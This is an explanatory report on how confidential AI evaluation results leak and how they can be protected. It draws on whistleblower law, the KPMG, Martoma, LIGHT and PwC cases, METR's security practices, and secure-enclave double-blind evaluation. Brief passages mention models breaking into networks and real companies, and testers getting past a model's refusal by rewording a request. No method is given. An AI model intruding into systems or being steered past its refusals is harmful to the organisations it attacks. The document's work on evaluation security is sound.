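Confidentiality agreements can discourage even lawful reports. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in 2024 that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risks. Whether the law protects someone who speaks anyway depends on who they work for, what they report and who they tell.

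California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

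Balesni, Korbak and Wang probably had jobs of this kind. Their warnings to executives might qualify for protection if they met the act's threshold for danger, but the act doesn't cover disclosures to METR or Greenblatt. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees more generally when they report a suspected violation of the law to the government or to someone inside the company who can act on it. It doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients either, and it gives little protection to employees who report conduct that is dangerous but legal.

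Neither law clearly covers outside evaluators or independent contractors. Some federal protections do reach them:

- The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives any individual immunity from trade-secret claims for confidentially telling a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of the law, if that is the only purpose. In the invented case, this could cover the penetration tester's report to the regulator, but it would not stop the evaluator from ending the tester's contract.
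- Securities rules forbid anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.
- The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, protects people who report shareholder fraud. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court extended this to employees of private contractors that work for public companies. An evaluator's employee testing a model for Google might qualify, but only for a report about fraud or a similar offence, and courts have disagreed about how far the ruling goes.

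The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover independent contractors as well as employees and would protect reports of dangers that break no existing law. The European Union's whistleblower directive already covers self-employed people and the staff of contractors and suppliers, but only for reports of breaches of listed EU laws, which include the AI Act. Under the directive, people are generally expected to go to the organisation or a public authority before they go to the press.

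These laws mainly protect individuals. An evaluator that wants to warn the public about a client's model usually depends on the publication rights it has negotiated, and a client that dislikes the warning can hire another evaluator next time.

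## Court and regulatory records from auditing, drug trials and tax advice

In the AI cases so far, outsiders have had to rely on what companies, dismissed staff and anonymous sources chose to tell them. In auditing, medicine and tax, investigators with legal powers have traced leaked secrets from holder to recipient. They could demand emails and question people under oath, so they often established why someone passed on a secret and what the recipient did with it. Researchers who studied shared auditors statistically could only infer such transfers from prices.

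In four cases similar enough to AI evaluation to be useful, people received confidential information for one limited purpose and used it for another. The cases can't show how often this happens, because investigators tend to pursue leaks that involve a lot of money or a public scandal, and the leakers they catch may be clumsier than the rest.

### KPMG and the secret inspection lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects American audit firms. It selects some of a firm's audits, keeps the selection secret until it notifies the firm, and then checks the files for mistakes. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what KPMG staff did next in *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). KPMG admitted the facts in that order.

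The leaked lists resembled held-out test questions more than test results, because a firm that knows which files the inspectors will open can improve only those files.

Brian Sweet worked on the PCAOB team that inspected KPMG until the firm hired him in 2015. Before leaving, he copied the regulator's list of planned KPMG inspections and its selection criteria to a personal hard drive. Sweet testified that his new colleagues asked him over lunch on his first day whether the PCAOB planned to inspect a particular bank's audit. The next day David Middendorf, the partner responsible for audit quality, told him to remember where his paycheck came from, and Sweet soon handed over the list.

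The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked the files for all but two of the audits. The firm used it mainly to prepare staff for the inspectors' questions. Sweet also shared the selection criteria with a consultant KPMG was paying to predict future inspections.

Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder, who still worked at the PCAOB, sent him a confidential document while he was pressing KPMG to hire her. She joined the firm in August 2015. In March 2016, Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector, was furious at missing a promotion. Later that month he phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 clients due for inspection.

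This time the files were still open, because auditors had 45 days after issuing a report to assemble the final paperwork. KPMG staff reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes. To hide the reason, a partner told colleagues that the reviews were routine work on all 35 banks in a monitoring programme.

KPMG's results improved sharply. Inspectors had often criticised how it audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, but in 2016 they made no comments on these and singled out two of the reviewed audits for their quality. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in the work on loan allowances in six. If each of the seven reviewed audits had the same 60% chance of a deficiency, independently of the others, the chance of finding none would have been 0.4⁷, or about 0.2%. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors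 may have looked harder once they knew about the cheating, but the list almost certainly made KPMG look better than it was.

In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 clients. Sweet warned one KPMG partner about her coming inspection, and the partner suspected that the firm had obtained confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB nearly two years after Sweet had copied the first files. KPMG could have reported the leak sooner. Scott Marcello, the head of its audit practice, learned of it in March 2016 and at first did nothing, according to JD Supra. The PCAOB later penalised him for failing to supervise his staff, the first time it had punished anyone for this.

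KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over its illicit use of PCAOB data and cheating on internal training exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception. Middendorf was sentenced to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*.

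The convictions were later overturned. In 2022 an appeals court ruled in another case that advance knowledge of a government agency's planned regulation was not government property. The law firm King & Spalding explains that prosecutors then conceded they had not proved the PCAOB's information was property either, and in December 2023 the court sent the case back for dismissal. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that Holder, Sweet and two KPMG partners also had their convictions overturned. A government institute's unpublished list of AI tests might not count as property either, which would leave the same gap in the law.

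### Gilman, Martoma and the Alzheimer's trial

Sidney Gilman, a physician, chaired the safety monitoring committee for a trial of bapineuzumab, an experimental Alzheimer's drug that the companies Elan and Wyeth were developing together. He leaked test results to Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund SAC Capital who had bought shares in both companies. The Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Martoma* (2017) describes how the two men worked together. The court amended its opinion in 2018 but again upheld Martoma's conviction.

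Martoma found Gilman through an expert network, a firm that arranges paid conversations between investors and specialists. Such conversations are legal if the specialist sticks to public information and general expertise, and Gilman's consulting contract barred him from disclosing anything confidential. SAC paid the network, which paid Gilman around $1,000 an hour. The two men had about 43 consultations.

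Gilman passed on confidential updates about the drug's safety. He also told Martoma when the committee would meet, so Martoma could book a consultation shortly afterwards. A second doctor on the trial, Joel Ross, charged about $1,500 an hour and described how his patients were responding.

Gilman did not see the final results on whether the drug worked until mid-July 2008, when the companies chose him to present them at a conference on 29 July. The events then moved quickly:

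- On 17 July, a day after seeing the results, Gilman discussed them with Martoma by phone for about 90 minutes.
- On 19 July Martoma visited Gilman in Michigan, where Gilman showed him the slides for the presentation.
- On 20 July Martoma spoke for about 20 minutes with SAC's owner, Steven Cohen.
- On 21 July SAC began placing trades that would pay off if the two companies' shares fell.

The results were disappointing. By the end of the day after the presentation, Elan's shares had fallen about 42% and Wyeth's about 12%. SAC had made about $80.3 million and avoided losses of $194.6 million. Martoma received a $9 million bonus, largely because of these trades.

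If each consultation lasted an hour, Gilman's would have cost SAC about $43,000, while the final results were worth roughly 6,400 times as much to the fund. In Ho's model of outsourced research, a buyer can likewise outbid whatever the owner pays for loyalty. But Gilman does not seem to have looked for the highest bidder. According to Courthouse News, he testified that he thought of Martoma as being like his late son. Checks on his finances would not have revealed this motive.

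The court's account also shows that sealing the final results on effectiveness left Gilman only 13 days in which he could leak them, although he needed just one day to do so. He consulted for Martoma long before the trial ended, but he could not leak those results earlier because he had not seen them.

Prosecutors charged Martoma in November 2012, more than four years after the trades. A jury convicted him in February 2014, and he later received nine years in prison, one of the longest sentences for insider trading (Law360, 2017). Gilman testified against him under a non-prosecution agreement.

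### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial shows how a leak can damage the test itself. Orexigen, a small biotechnology company, had developed a weight-loss drug called Contrave. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to know whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and similar events, so in 2012 Orexigen began a trial in which nearly 9,000 patients took either Contrave or a placebo. An independent committee would analyse the data after a quarter of the planned number of events had occurred, and Orexigen could use this interim result to apply for approval before the trial ended.

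The most detailed account is in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (Tashima, 2018), an appeals court ruling in a lawsuit by investors. The court was deciding whether the suit could proceed, so its account summarises the investors' allegations, which had not been tested at trial. The committee shared the interim result in November 2013 under a plan that limited access to Orexigen staff who needed it for the FDA application. When the trial's administrators asked who knew the result, Orexigen named more than 100 people with a financial interest in the trial.

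The FDA similarly found that Orexigen had revealed the result to a wide group inside the company and to outside business partners, according to Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study*. The FDA approved Contrave in September 2014 but said the breach had undermined its confidence in the trial, and it required a new one.

The result then became public through a patent application. Orexigen had filed the application, which included the interim data, confidentially in July 2014 and later asked the patent office to publish it. On 3 March 2015 the office published it, and Orexigen announced the data to investors. Contrave had apparently cut heart attacks and similar events by 41%. Orexigen's shares rose as high as $9.37, from a close of $5.79 the day before.

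By the halfway point, most of the apparent benefit had gone. The Cleveland Clinic (2016), which directed the trial, reported a final count of 102 patients with an event on placebo and 90 on Contrave. These 192 events were half the number planned, so the interim analysis must have used about 96. If the two groups were equal in size, a 41% reduction means roughly 60 events on placebo and 36 on Contrave. The next 96 must then have been about 42 on placebo and 54 on Contrave. The early figure was probably mostly due to chance, as the FDA had warned Orexigen it might be.

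The trial's steering committee voted unanimously to stop. Its chair, Steven Nissen, said in TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* that the committee had not wanted to stop the trial but had no choice after the release. With only half the planned events, the trial could not show whether Contrave was safe for the heart.

In 2025 European regulators concluded that the drug's heart safety beyond 12 months was still not established and that a new study would report results in 2028, according to the EMA's *Mysimba* (the drug's European name). The leak can't be the only reason for this uncertainty, because other research could have answered the question in the meantime, but it deprived patients and doctors of the trial that was closest to answering it.

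Orexigen seems to have had commercial reasons for publishing, since it wanted a patent and investors welcomed the news. Its executives were also sued for allegedly misleading investors about the trial. The appeals court let part of that lawsuit continue, but by then the company had filed for bankruptcy.

### How drug trials seal interim results

Researchers keep interim results secret because knowing them can change how people behave during the rest of the trial. A LIGHT patient who read that Contrave protected the heart would have had a good reason to leave the trial, since they might be taking a placebo, especially once a doctor could prescribe the drug. ECA Academy's *FDA's Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* lists what could be affected if investigators know the data, including recruitment, whether patients follow the treatment and how doctors assess the outcome.

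Many large trials therefore use a data monitoring committee. The sponsor, usually the drug's developer, appoints its members, but the committee should be independent of the sponsor and of the people running the trial. The FDA's draft guideline *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) notes that this committee is often the only group that can compare the treatments while data is still coming in. The committee normally recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The FDA strongly recommends a committee when patients risk death or serious illness, but its regulations require one only for certain emergency trials without patients' consent.

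Adaptive trials, in which researchers adjust the design as results arrive, need further precautions. ECA Academy's summary of the FDA's advice lists three:

1. A written plan names who may see which data, and when.
2. The people who prepare the interim analysis work separately from those who run the trial.
3. Sponsor staff see interim data only in limited situations, such as when they need it to choose a dose.

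LIGHT had a committee and an access plan, but its design still gave the sponsor an interim result. Pink Sheet's *CV Trial Interim Data Disclosures Need FDA Guidance, Stakeholders Say* describes two ways to reduce that risk. The sponsor could confine the data to "firewalled" employees, or the committee could report only that the drug had passed a safety threshold. Under the second option, Orexigen would have learned that Contrave did not double the risk of heart attacks and similar events, which was the question at that stage, without learning the 41% figure.

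An AI evaluator could do the same for some readers. In the invented case, a regulator deciding whether the model needs stronger safeguards might need to know only that it broke into more than half of the 50 networks, but the developer needs the details of the repair-job trick to fix the problem.

### PwC Australia and the tax plans

Peter Collins, the head of international tax at the accounting firm PwC Australia, leaked government policy plans. The Australian Treasury had consulted him from 2013 about laws to stop multinational companies avoiding tax. Governments consult such specialists for their knowledge of how companies might get around a new law, and companies pay them for the same knowledge.

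Collins signed several confidentiality agreements and then shared the plans with colleagues. PwC staff used the plans to win clients, many of them American companies, that wanted to restructure before one of the laws took effect on 1 January 2016. The early fees were about A$2.5 million, according to internal emails.

The Australian Taxation Office became suspicious in 2016 when it saw companies sidestep the new law unusually quickly. Getting proof took years, partly because PwC claimed that legal privilege protected many of its documents. In late 2022 the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax advisers, cancelled Collins's registration and barred him from registering again for two years. It also ordered PwC to train its staff on conflicts of interest.

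PwC suffered much more once the public learned of the leak. Newspapers reported the board's findings in January 2023, and that May an Australian Senate committee released 144 pages of emails. Dozens of partners and staff had sent or received them, though this does not prove that each of them knew the contents were confidential. The firm's chief executive resigned, the Treasury referred the case to the police, and PwC sold its government consulting business for A$1. The loss of government clients might deter leaks, which the original order to train staff would hardly have done.

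### The four cases compared with AI evaluation

| Case | Motive | Recipient | Number of holders | Time to detection | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG and the PCAOB | Better inspection results; jobs for former regulators | The firm under inspection | Three leakers; at least six people at KPMG knew | Nearly two years | $50 million from KPMG; courts later threw out the criminal convictions |
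| Gilman and Martoma | Consulting fees and personal attachment | A hedge-fund manager | Two doctors leaked, though only Gilman leaked the final results | Charges after more than four years | Nine years in prison for Martoma; no prosecution of Gilman |
| LIGHT | Probably a patent and investors' support | Company staff and partners, then the public | More than 100 before publication, as investors allege | About seven months at most for the first leak; publication exposed the second | A new trial and tighter access rules |
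| PwC Australia | Fees from clients | PwC colleagues, who used the plans to advise clients | Dozens of people on the emails | Suspicion in 2016; formal findings in 2022 | Two-year ban for Collins; PwC lost its government consulting business |

The KPMG case may be the most relevant to AI evaluators because the leak began with a job change. Testing a model takes similar skills to building one, so a developer would naturally recruit from the organisations that test its models. A confidentiality agreement still binds an evaluator who leaves, but a new employer can ask about the tests informally. Holder's case suggests that the risk starts before the move, when someone who wants a job at the company still has access to its tests. In October 2026, AI companies and evaluators discussed a limit on working for two developers at once, but it would not prevent this kind of leak.

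Investors could arrange paid expert calls with AI evaluators in much the same way. An investor might book an hour with the penetration tester to discuss trends in AI hacking, and the tester could reveal the repair-job trick while describing recent work. Even test dates could be valuable, as the committee's meeting dates were to Martoma. This supports METR's decision to treat release dates as highly sensitive.

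A single AI test result would probably move share prices less than the bapineuzumab data did. Elan was a relatively small company that depended heavily on one drug, whereas Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. Prediction markets on release dates are also far smaller than stock markets, so it would be hard to make $275 million on them. A rival developer might still pay well for a result, and unlike a hedge fund, it would not need to make a trade that leaves a record.

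In three of the cases, people noticed the leak through its effects. KPMG's partner received an oddly specific warning, the two drug companies' shares fell just after SAC had sold, and PwC's clients avoided a new tax suspiciously quickly. A developer that changed its research plans after reading a rival's scores would leave much weaker evidence, because developers do this all the time for other reasons. Evaluators could copy LIGHT's administrators, who asked for the names of everyone who knew the result and compared the list with the plan.

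A leaked score also does less damage to an AI test than the interim result did to LIGHT. Unlike a patient, a model will not drop out because of news coverage, and testers can often repeat an experiment in days, whereas nobody could quickly recruit another 9,000 patients and follow them for years. Leaked test questions do more harm because the developer can train on them, but evaluators can respond as the PCAOB did when it inspected ten audits that KPMG had not known to prepare for inspection. Epoch AI similarly used held-out problems to check OpenAI's scores. This works only if the evaluator has kept some good questions in reserve.

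## Technical and organisational limits on access

AI evaluators try to limit who sees a result and for how long, as the drug companies did when they kept their final results from Gilman until shortly before he presented them. METR has published its practice as it stood on 17 February 2026. Within the next three months, its key was stolen and its transcripts were exposed, which partly tested that practice.

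### METR's confidentiality policy

METR assigns information to one of six confidentiality levels, the lowest of which is public. Unlike its four categories of company data, these levels also cover METR's funding, policy work and relationships with developers. At the highest level, only the researchers directly involved in an evaluation may know which developer made the model, what the model can do and when the tests take place. METR shares its own methods and test tasks more widely inside the organisation and eventually publishes much of that work.

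METR's secrecy levels mainly prevent careless sharing. Each document and chat channel has its level as a prefix, so staff do not have to remember how secret it is. Staff must mark a document for outside sharing before they can share it beyond METR, whereas anyone with the link could open the files at Surge AI and Scale AI. METR also manages channel membership centrally, so a researcher cannot casually add a colleague.

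Codenames protect against eavesdroppers and people who glimpse a screen. Staff say "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the developer. Codenames are less useful against someone who reads a whole transcript, because the model's output may include its real name or its developer's.

A result could also leak through METR's code. Its agents, the programs that let a model use tools, are public, and its core staff can read the code that analyses results. If a researcher added settings for an unannounced model to either, many people could learn that the model exists. METR therefore makes a secret copy of the code for each evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation can open. Its evaluation platform restricts transcripts to the same people. This keeps results from curious colleagues and from anyone who takes over a colleague's account.

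Conversation is harder to control. New METR employees practise its standard replies to sensitive questions in one-to-one sessions with live mock questioning. Someone who knows the rules may still answer a friendly question at a conference before thinking, and practice should make this less likely. It won't stop someone who wants to leak, so METR also checks backgrounds and references and limits how much any one person knows.

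METR also logs slips and near misses and reviews them. The log can reveal a weak rule before it causes a serious leak, but only if people admit their mistakes. This may be why METR deliberately praises staff who handle secrets carefully. METR does not appear to have published any figures from the log, so outsiders cannot tell whether slips have become rarer.

Other measures target intruders. Staff log in with FIDO2, a standard that ties each login to a device the person holds, so a fake website cannot capture a reusable password. Most services also accept only devices that METR has approved. The hackers who targeted METR in May tried stolen passwords and phishing, and METR does not report that either worked. METR's systems also escalate any security alert that stays unresolved for 12 hours. This did not help with the March theft, because nobody recognised the stolen key's usage as suspicious.

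These controls contributed to METR's SOC 2 Type I certification. In a Type I audit, the auditor examines whether controls are suitably designed on a given date, not whether they work over the following months.

### METR's changes after the incidents

The March theft began on a researcher's personal server, which most of these controls did not cover. METR has since tightened its rules on such machines and now requires a security review before researchers put an application on the public internet. It has also added spending alerts to its keys where it can and removed false alarms from its monitoring.

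An alert set at $10,000 a day would probably have caught the March thief quickly, but METR's legitimate evaluations also use a lot of computing, so a low threshold would bring back the false alarms. Spending alerts don't help when someone copies results, where the extended logging of database queries is more relevant.

METR also made its credentials expire sooner, narrowed many permissions and shut down old systems that gave attackers more targets. It hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer and paid its consultants, Calif, to attack its systems as an intruder would. No results of those attacks seem to be public. The changes were in place by 30 July 2026, so recently that the lack of further reported incidents is only weak evidence that they work.

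### The RUSI taskforce's controls

METR designed its measures for itself. Hurel and colleagues propose controls for the whole field and assign responsibility for each. These are the ones that matter most for test results:

| Control | How it protects results | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials that expire automatically | Access ends on time even if everyone forgets about it | Developer |
| Data-loss prevention software | The software looks for confidential material in outgoing files and messages and can block it | Developer |
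| Secure work environments | Evaluators can read transcripts without storing them on ordinary laptops | Developer |
| Need-to-know approval | Fewer people become holders | Developer |
| Offboarding procedures and termination checklists | People who leave lose their accounts | Developer and evaluator |
| Policies on storing, sending and keeping transcripts | A thief finds fewer old transcripts | Developer and evaluator |

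The taskforce assigns every technical control to the developer and none of its controls to the evaluator alone. This makes sense when evaluators work on the developer's systems, but an evaluator that keeps results needs the same technical controls on its own systems. METR's exposed transcripts, for example, were in METR's own database, where no developer could have installed data-loss prevention software.

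Data-loss prevention software works best on text with recognisable labels, such as METR's level prefixes. It would probably miss a message from the penetration tester that described the repair-job trick in ordinary words.

Deleting test transcripts sooner leaves less to steal, but it can also destroy evidence of safety problems. If an evaluator tests one model a month, a thief could find 24 sets of transcripts if the evaluator keeps them for two years, or three if it keeps them for three months. However, Anthropic had to search its old evaluation runs to discover that its models had broken into real companies. Evaluators could instead move old transcripts to storage with no internet connection, which makes them harder to steal but slower to search.

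The taskforce did not test any of these controls. They are standard in other industries, so they are sensible recommendations, but nobody has measured how much they reduce leaks from AI evaluations.

### Work on the developer's premises

A developer can keep transcripts off an evaluator's systems by having the evaluator's staff work at its offices. METR worked on site at OpenAI for six days when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

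In the invented case, the six researchers would use the developer's laptops in the developer's building and leave them there when they went home. The laptops would block memory sticks and personal email, and record which files each person opened. A fault in the evaluator's website could not expose the transcripts, because the evaluator would have no copies.

The researchers would still remember the score and the repair-job trick, and they could photograph a screen. Wada leaked the names of 13 KPMG clients by reading them aloud over the phone, which no control on copying would have prevented. During METR's investigation, OpenAI's main technical contact and a METR contractor also talked on Signal. OpenAI's control of its own computers did not cover those conversations, whether or not they included anything confidential.

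Working on site also puts the test tasks on the developer's machines, where the developer may be able to read them. The evaluator loses some independence too, because the developer decides which tools the laptops can run and when the building is open. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) mentions secure facilities alongside tight limits on the questions outsiders may ask, and argues that routine scrutiny needs scalable technical infrastructure.

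### Secure enclaves

An evaluation normally puts one side's secrets at risk, because either the evaluator sends its test questions to the developer's computers or the developer gives the evaluator the model's weights. Developers rarely agree to share the weights because they may restrict them even among their own staff, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes. In a double-blind evaluation, both sides send their secrets to a third location that neither can inspect.

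A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the enclave starts, the chip creates a new encryption key and uses it to scramble everything the enclave holds in memory. An administrator who copied the memory would get gibberish. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

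Each side also needs to know which program will handle its data. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into every chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of all the software in the enclave. Changing even one line of that software changes the fingerprint. Each side sends its data only if the fingerprint matches that of the software it agreed to.

A matching fingerprint proves which software is running, but that software could still copy the data out, so both sides have to inspect it. They also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume it will not conspire with the company that owns the computers. Sometimes they must trust that company as well. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford group's demonstration that ran on Microsoft's cloud and depended on Microsoft's honesty, because some of the cloud software could not be inspected.

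### Double-blind evaluation step by step

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes PySyft, the software that coordinated Google's double-blind trial in August 2026. There were two evaluators. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a local context. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe has seven steps:

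1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its prompts and the code that analyses the answers.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Both sides ask for the signed fingerprint and check it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can share a mock version of its material, such as fake questions in the right format, for the other to practise on.
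5. Each side uploads its real material and its code. It may black out trade secrets in the code, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side, or sides, they agreed on beforehand.

The trial hid both the prompts and the model's responses from Google, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. But AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses, so AVERI held the results as it would in any other evaluation. The procedure protected the weights and the held-out test questions. The enclave would not have protected the decrypted responses if someone had stolen a laptop containing them.

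The trial put no pre-deployment results at risk, because the model was already public. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, more than a year before the trial.

The two sides could have agreed to release only a total score, but that would have left out the repair-job trick. Even totals can reveal more than intended. Suppose the evaluator in the invented case reports 31 successes out of 50, then drops a faulty task and reports 30 out of 49. Anyone who sees both totals and knows which task was dropped can tell that the model succeeded at it. Whoever approves the code therefore has to consider everything that earlier runs have released.

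The trial also required more trust in Google than the term "double-blind" suggests. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not check all of the code that runs Gemini, because some of it uses Google's proprietary functions and would have taken too much work to rewrite. Nobody outside Google could fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint, and the enclave ran on Google's cloud, so AVERI relied partly on Google to guarantee that its prompts were hidden from Google.

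This matters most if Google wanted to cheat. Accidental leaks are probably more common, and the enclave protects well against them because the prompts never enter Google's ordinary logs. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, which found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models it examined.

The trial showed that the procedure works with real secrets on both sides. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier pilot in 2024, in which OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI institute used GPT-2, a public model, and five rows of a public dataset. The participating organisations wrote the accounts of both tests, and neither account describes an attempt to break in and steal the secrets. The method's resistance to attack depends on the security of the chips and software it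 runs on.

### The controls against three known leaks and near misses

METR's limits on who could see which transcripts applied only inside its evaluation platform, so they did not protect private-model outputs that someone had misfiled in the database behind the public viewer. METR's new separate environment for public applications should limit the damage from a similar bug, but it would not protect a sensitive transcript misfiled there. A double-blind evaluation like AVERI's would not have prevented the exposure either, because the evaluator still ends up with readable responses. If the enclave had released only scores, METR would have had no transcripts to misfile.

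**The contractor's access to Mythos Preview.** The most direct defence is to check whether each person may use the particular model, and that check was probably missing. It applies least privilege, the principle that people get only the access their task requires, which Hurel and colleagues make the developer's responsibility. A rule that only approved devices can connect would also have kept the group's own computers out, though the contractor could still have typed in prompts for them. An enclave that ran only code approved by both sides would have been stricter still, since nobody could have used it to build websites. Codenames and practised replies do not stop someone with working credentials, and automatic expiry may not have stopped the contractor, whose job may still have been under way.

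None of these controls would have stopped Gilman, the drug-trial consultant, from leaking. He was authorised to see the final results and needed them for his presentation. A locked room and a company laptop would have kept him from showing Martoma the slides, but not from describing them. Mock questioning trains people who want to keep a secret, but Gilman chose to leak the results. The companies could have given him the results even later, but that might have hurt his presentation, and he needed only a day to leak them.

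A handful of researchers must read an AI evaluator's transcripts. The evaluator can keep that group small, but it still has to trust the people in it.

### Costs to the quality of an evaluation

When an evaluator restricts access to results among its own staff, fewer people can catch mistakes. If only six researchers can read the transcripts, a colleague who has seen the same fault in another test cannot point it out. METR reduces this problem by sharing its methods and tasks more widely than its results, so colleagues can at least check the design.

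Human work limits double-blind evaluation more than computing does. In the 2024 pilot, agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Evaluations involving real secrets also require contract negotiations and more code review. Trask and colleagues call this human work the main bottleneck and put the enclave's computing overhead at under 5%.

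Model size is another limit. The 2026 trial used a small Gemini model on a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, or at least 13 such chips. *Attestable Audits* (2025) notes that enclaves on these chips did not then support several chips working together. Trask and colleagues propose linking many of them securely as the next step. The 2024 pilot's report warns that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the model, so larger enclaves may create new leaks. Until enclaves can securely span many chips, the method suits small models better than the largest ones, where evaluators' findings are often the most sensitive.

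The trial also used only prompts and answers. In the invented case, the model needs tools and 50 simulated networks, all of which would have to fit inside the enclave. Testers also improvise. They may find something like the repair-job trick only by rewording a request after the model refuses. If each change to the test code needs the developer's approval, testers will try fewer ideas, and the developer will see more of their method.

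An experiment with training data rather than test results gives an idea of how much harder it is to work without seeing the material. In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, an outside evaluator searched more than 200,000 documents held by the research group EleutherAI for mentions of three biological agents. The evaluator wrote the search code using mock data. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on the real documents, inspected the results and released only a summary.

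The search for *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium, found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The search for RSV, a respiratory virus, found 60% of the relevant documents, but only 11% of those it flagged were relevant. Much of the error came from the simple keyword search, which would have made mistakes on readable documents too. But an evaluator who could read the documents would soon have noticed that nearly nine in ten of the RSV results were wrong, and could have changed the search. OpenMined suggests that a developer could release small samples to help evaluators catch such errors, though this would also give them more information that they could leak.

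## Contracts, publication rights and law

Even when few people read an evaluation's transcripts, there have to be rules for what those readers may do with them afterwards, and most of these rules are set by contract. A contract won't stop a determined leaker, but it sets limits that honest staff can follow and gives the developer a claim for damages when someone breaks them.

### What an evaluation contract can control

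A permitted-use clause lets the evaluator use what it learns for only one purpose, usually writing that client's report. In the invented case, it would forbid selling the score to a rival. Under a strict reading, it would also stop the evaluator from trying the repair-job trick on another client's model, which may well have the same weakness. The contract could let the evaluator reuse general methods but not a client's findings, though the trick is arguably both a method and a finding.

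A clause on onward sharing determines who else may hold the test results. It might require the evaluator to get the developer's consent before sending 12 transcripts to the penetration tester, and require the tester to make the same promises as the evaluator. If the tester signs only with the evaluator, the developer may have no contract claim against the tester and would have to pursue the evaluator. The clause should also cover documents that the evaluator and its contractors write. For example, a clause protecting only the files that Anthropic had sent would not have covered Surge AI's list of websites.

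Retention clauses set a date for deleting transcripts, and breach-notice clauses set a deadline for reporting a loss. The definition of a loss may matter more than the deadline. A duty to report only confirmed thefts of the client's own data would have covered neither METR's exposed transcripts nor the fault at Irregular. Legislation fills little of this gap. The EU's data protection law, for instance, generally requires an organisation to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, but only if the breach involves personal data, which an AI model's test scores are not.

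Conflict-of-interest clauses cover what the evaluator owns and whom else it works for. Under the conditions in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A contract can also restrict work for rivals, but usually only while the job lasts. California, where METR has its offices, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor after they leave, so a developer there could not easily keep a former evaluator from taking a job at a rival.

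The most disputed clauses concern publication. A redaction right lets the developer remove certain kinds of information from a report, whereas an approval right lets it block the report. With a narrow redaction right, the developer in the invented case could delete the wording of the repair-job trick, but the public would still learn that the model broke into 31 of 50 networks. Broader grounds for redaction make the right more like an approval right. For example, a right to remove all non-public information would cover almost every sentence of a report on an unreleased model.

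### The October 2026 negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later. But Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish.

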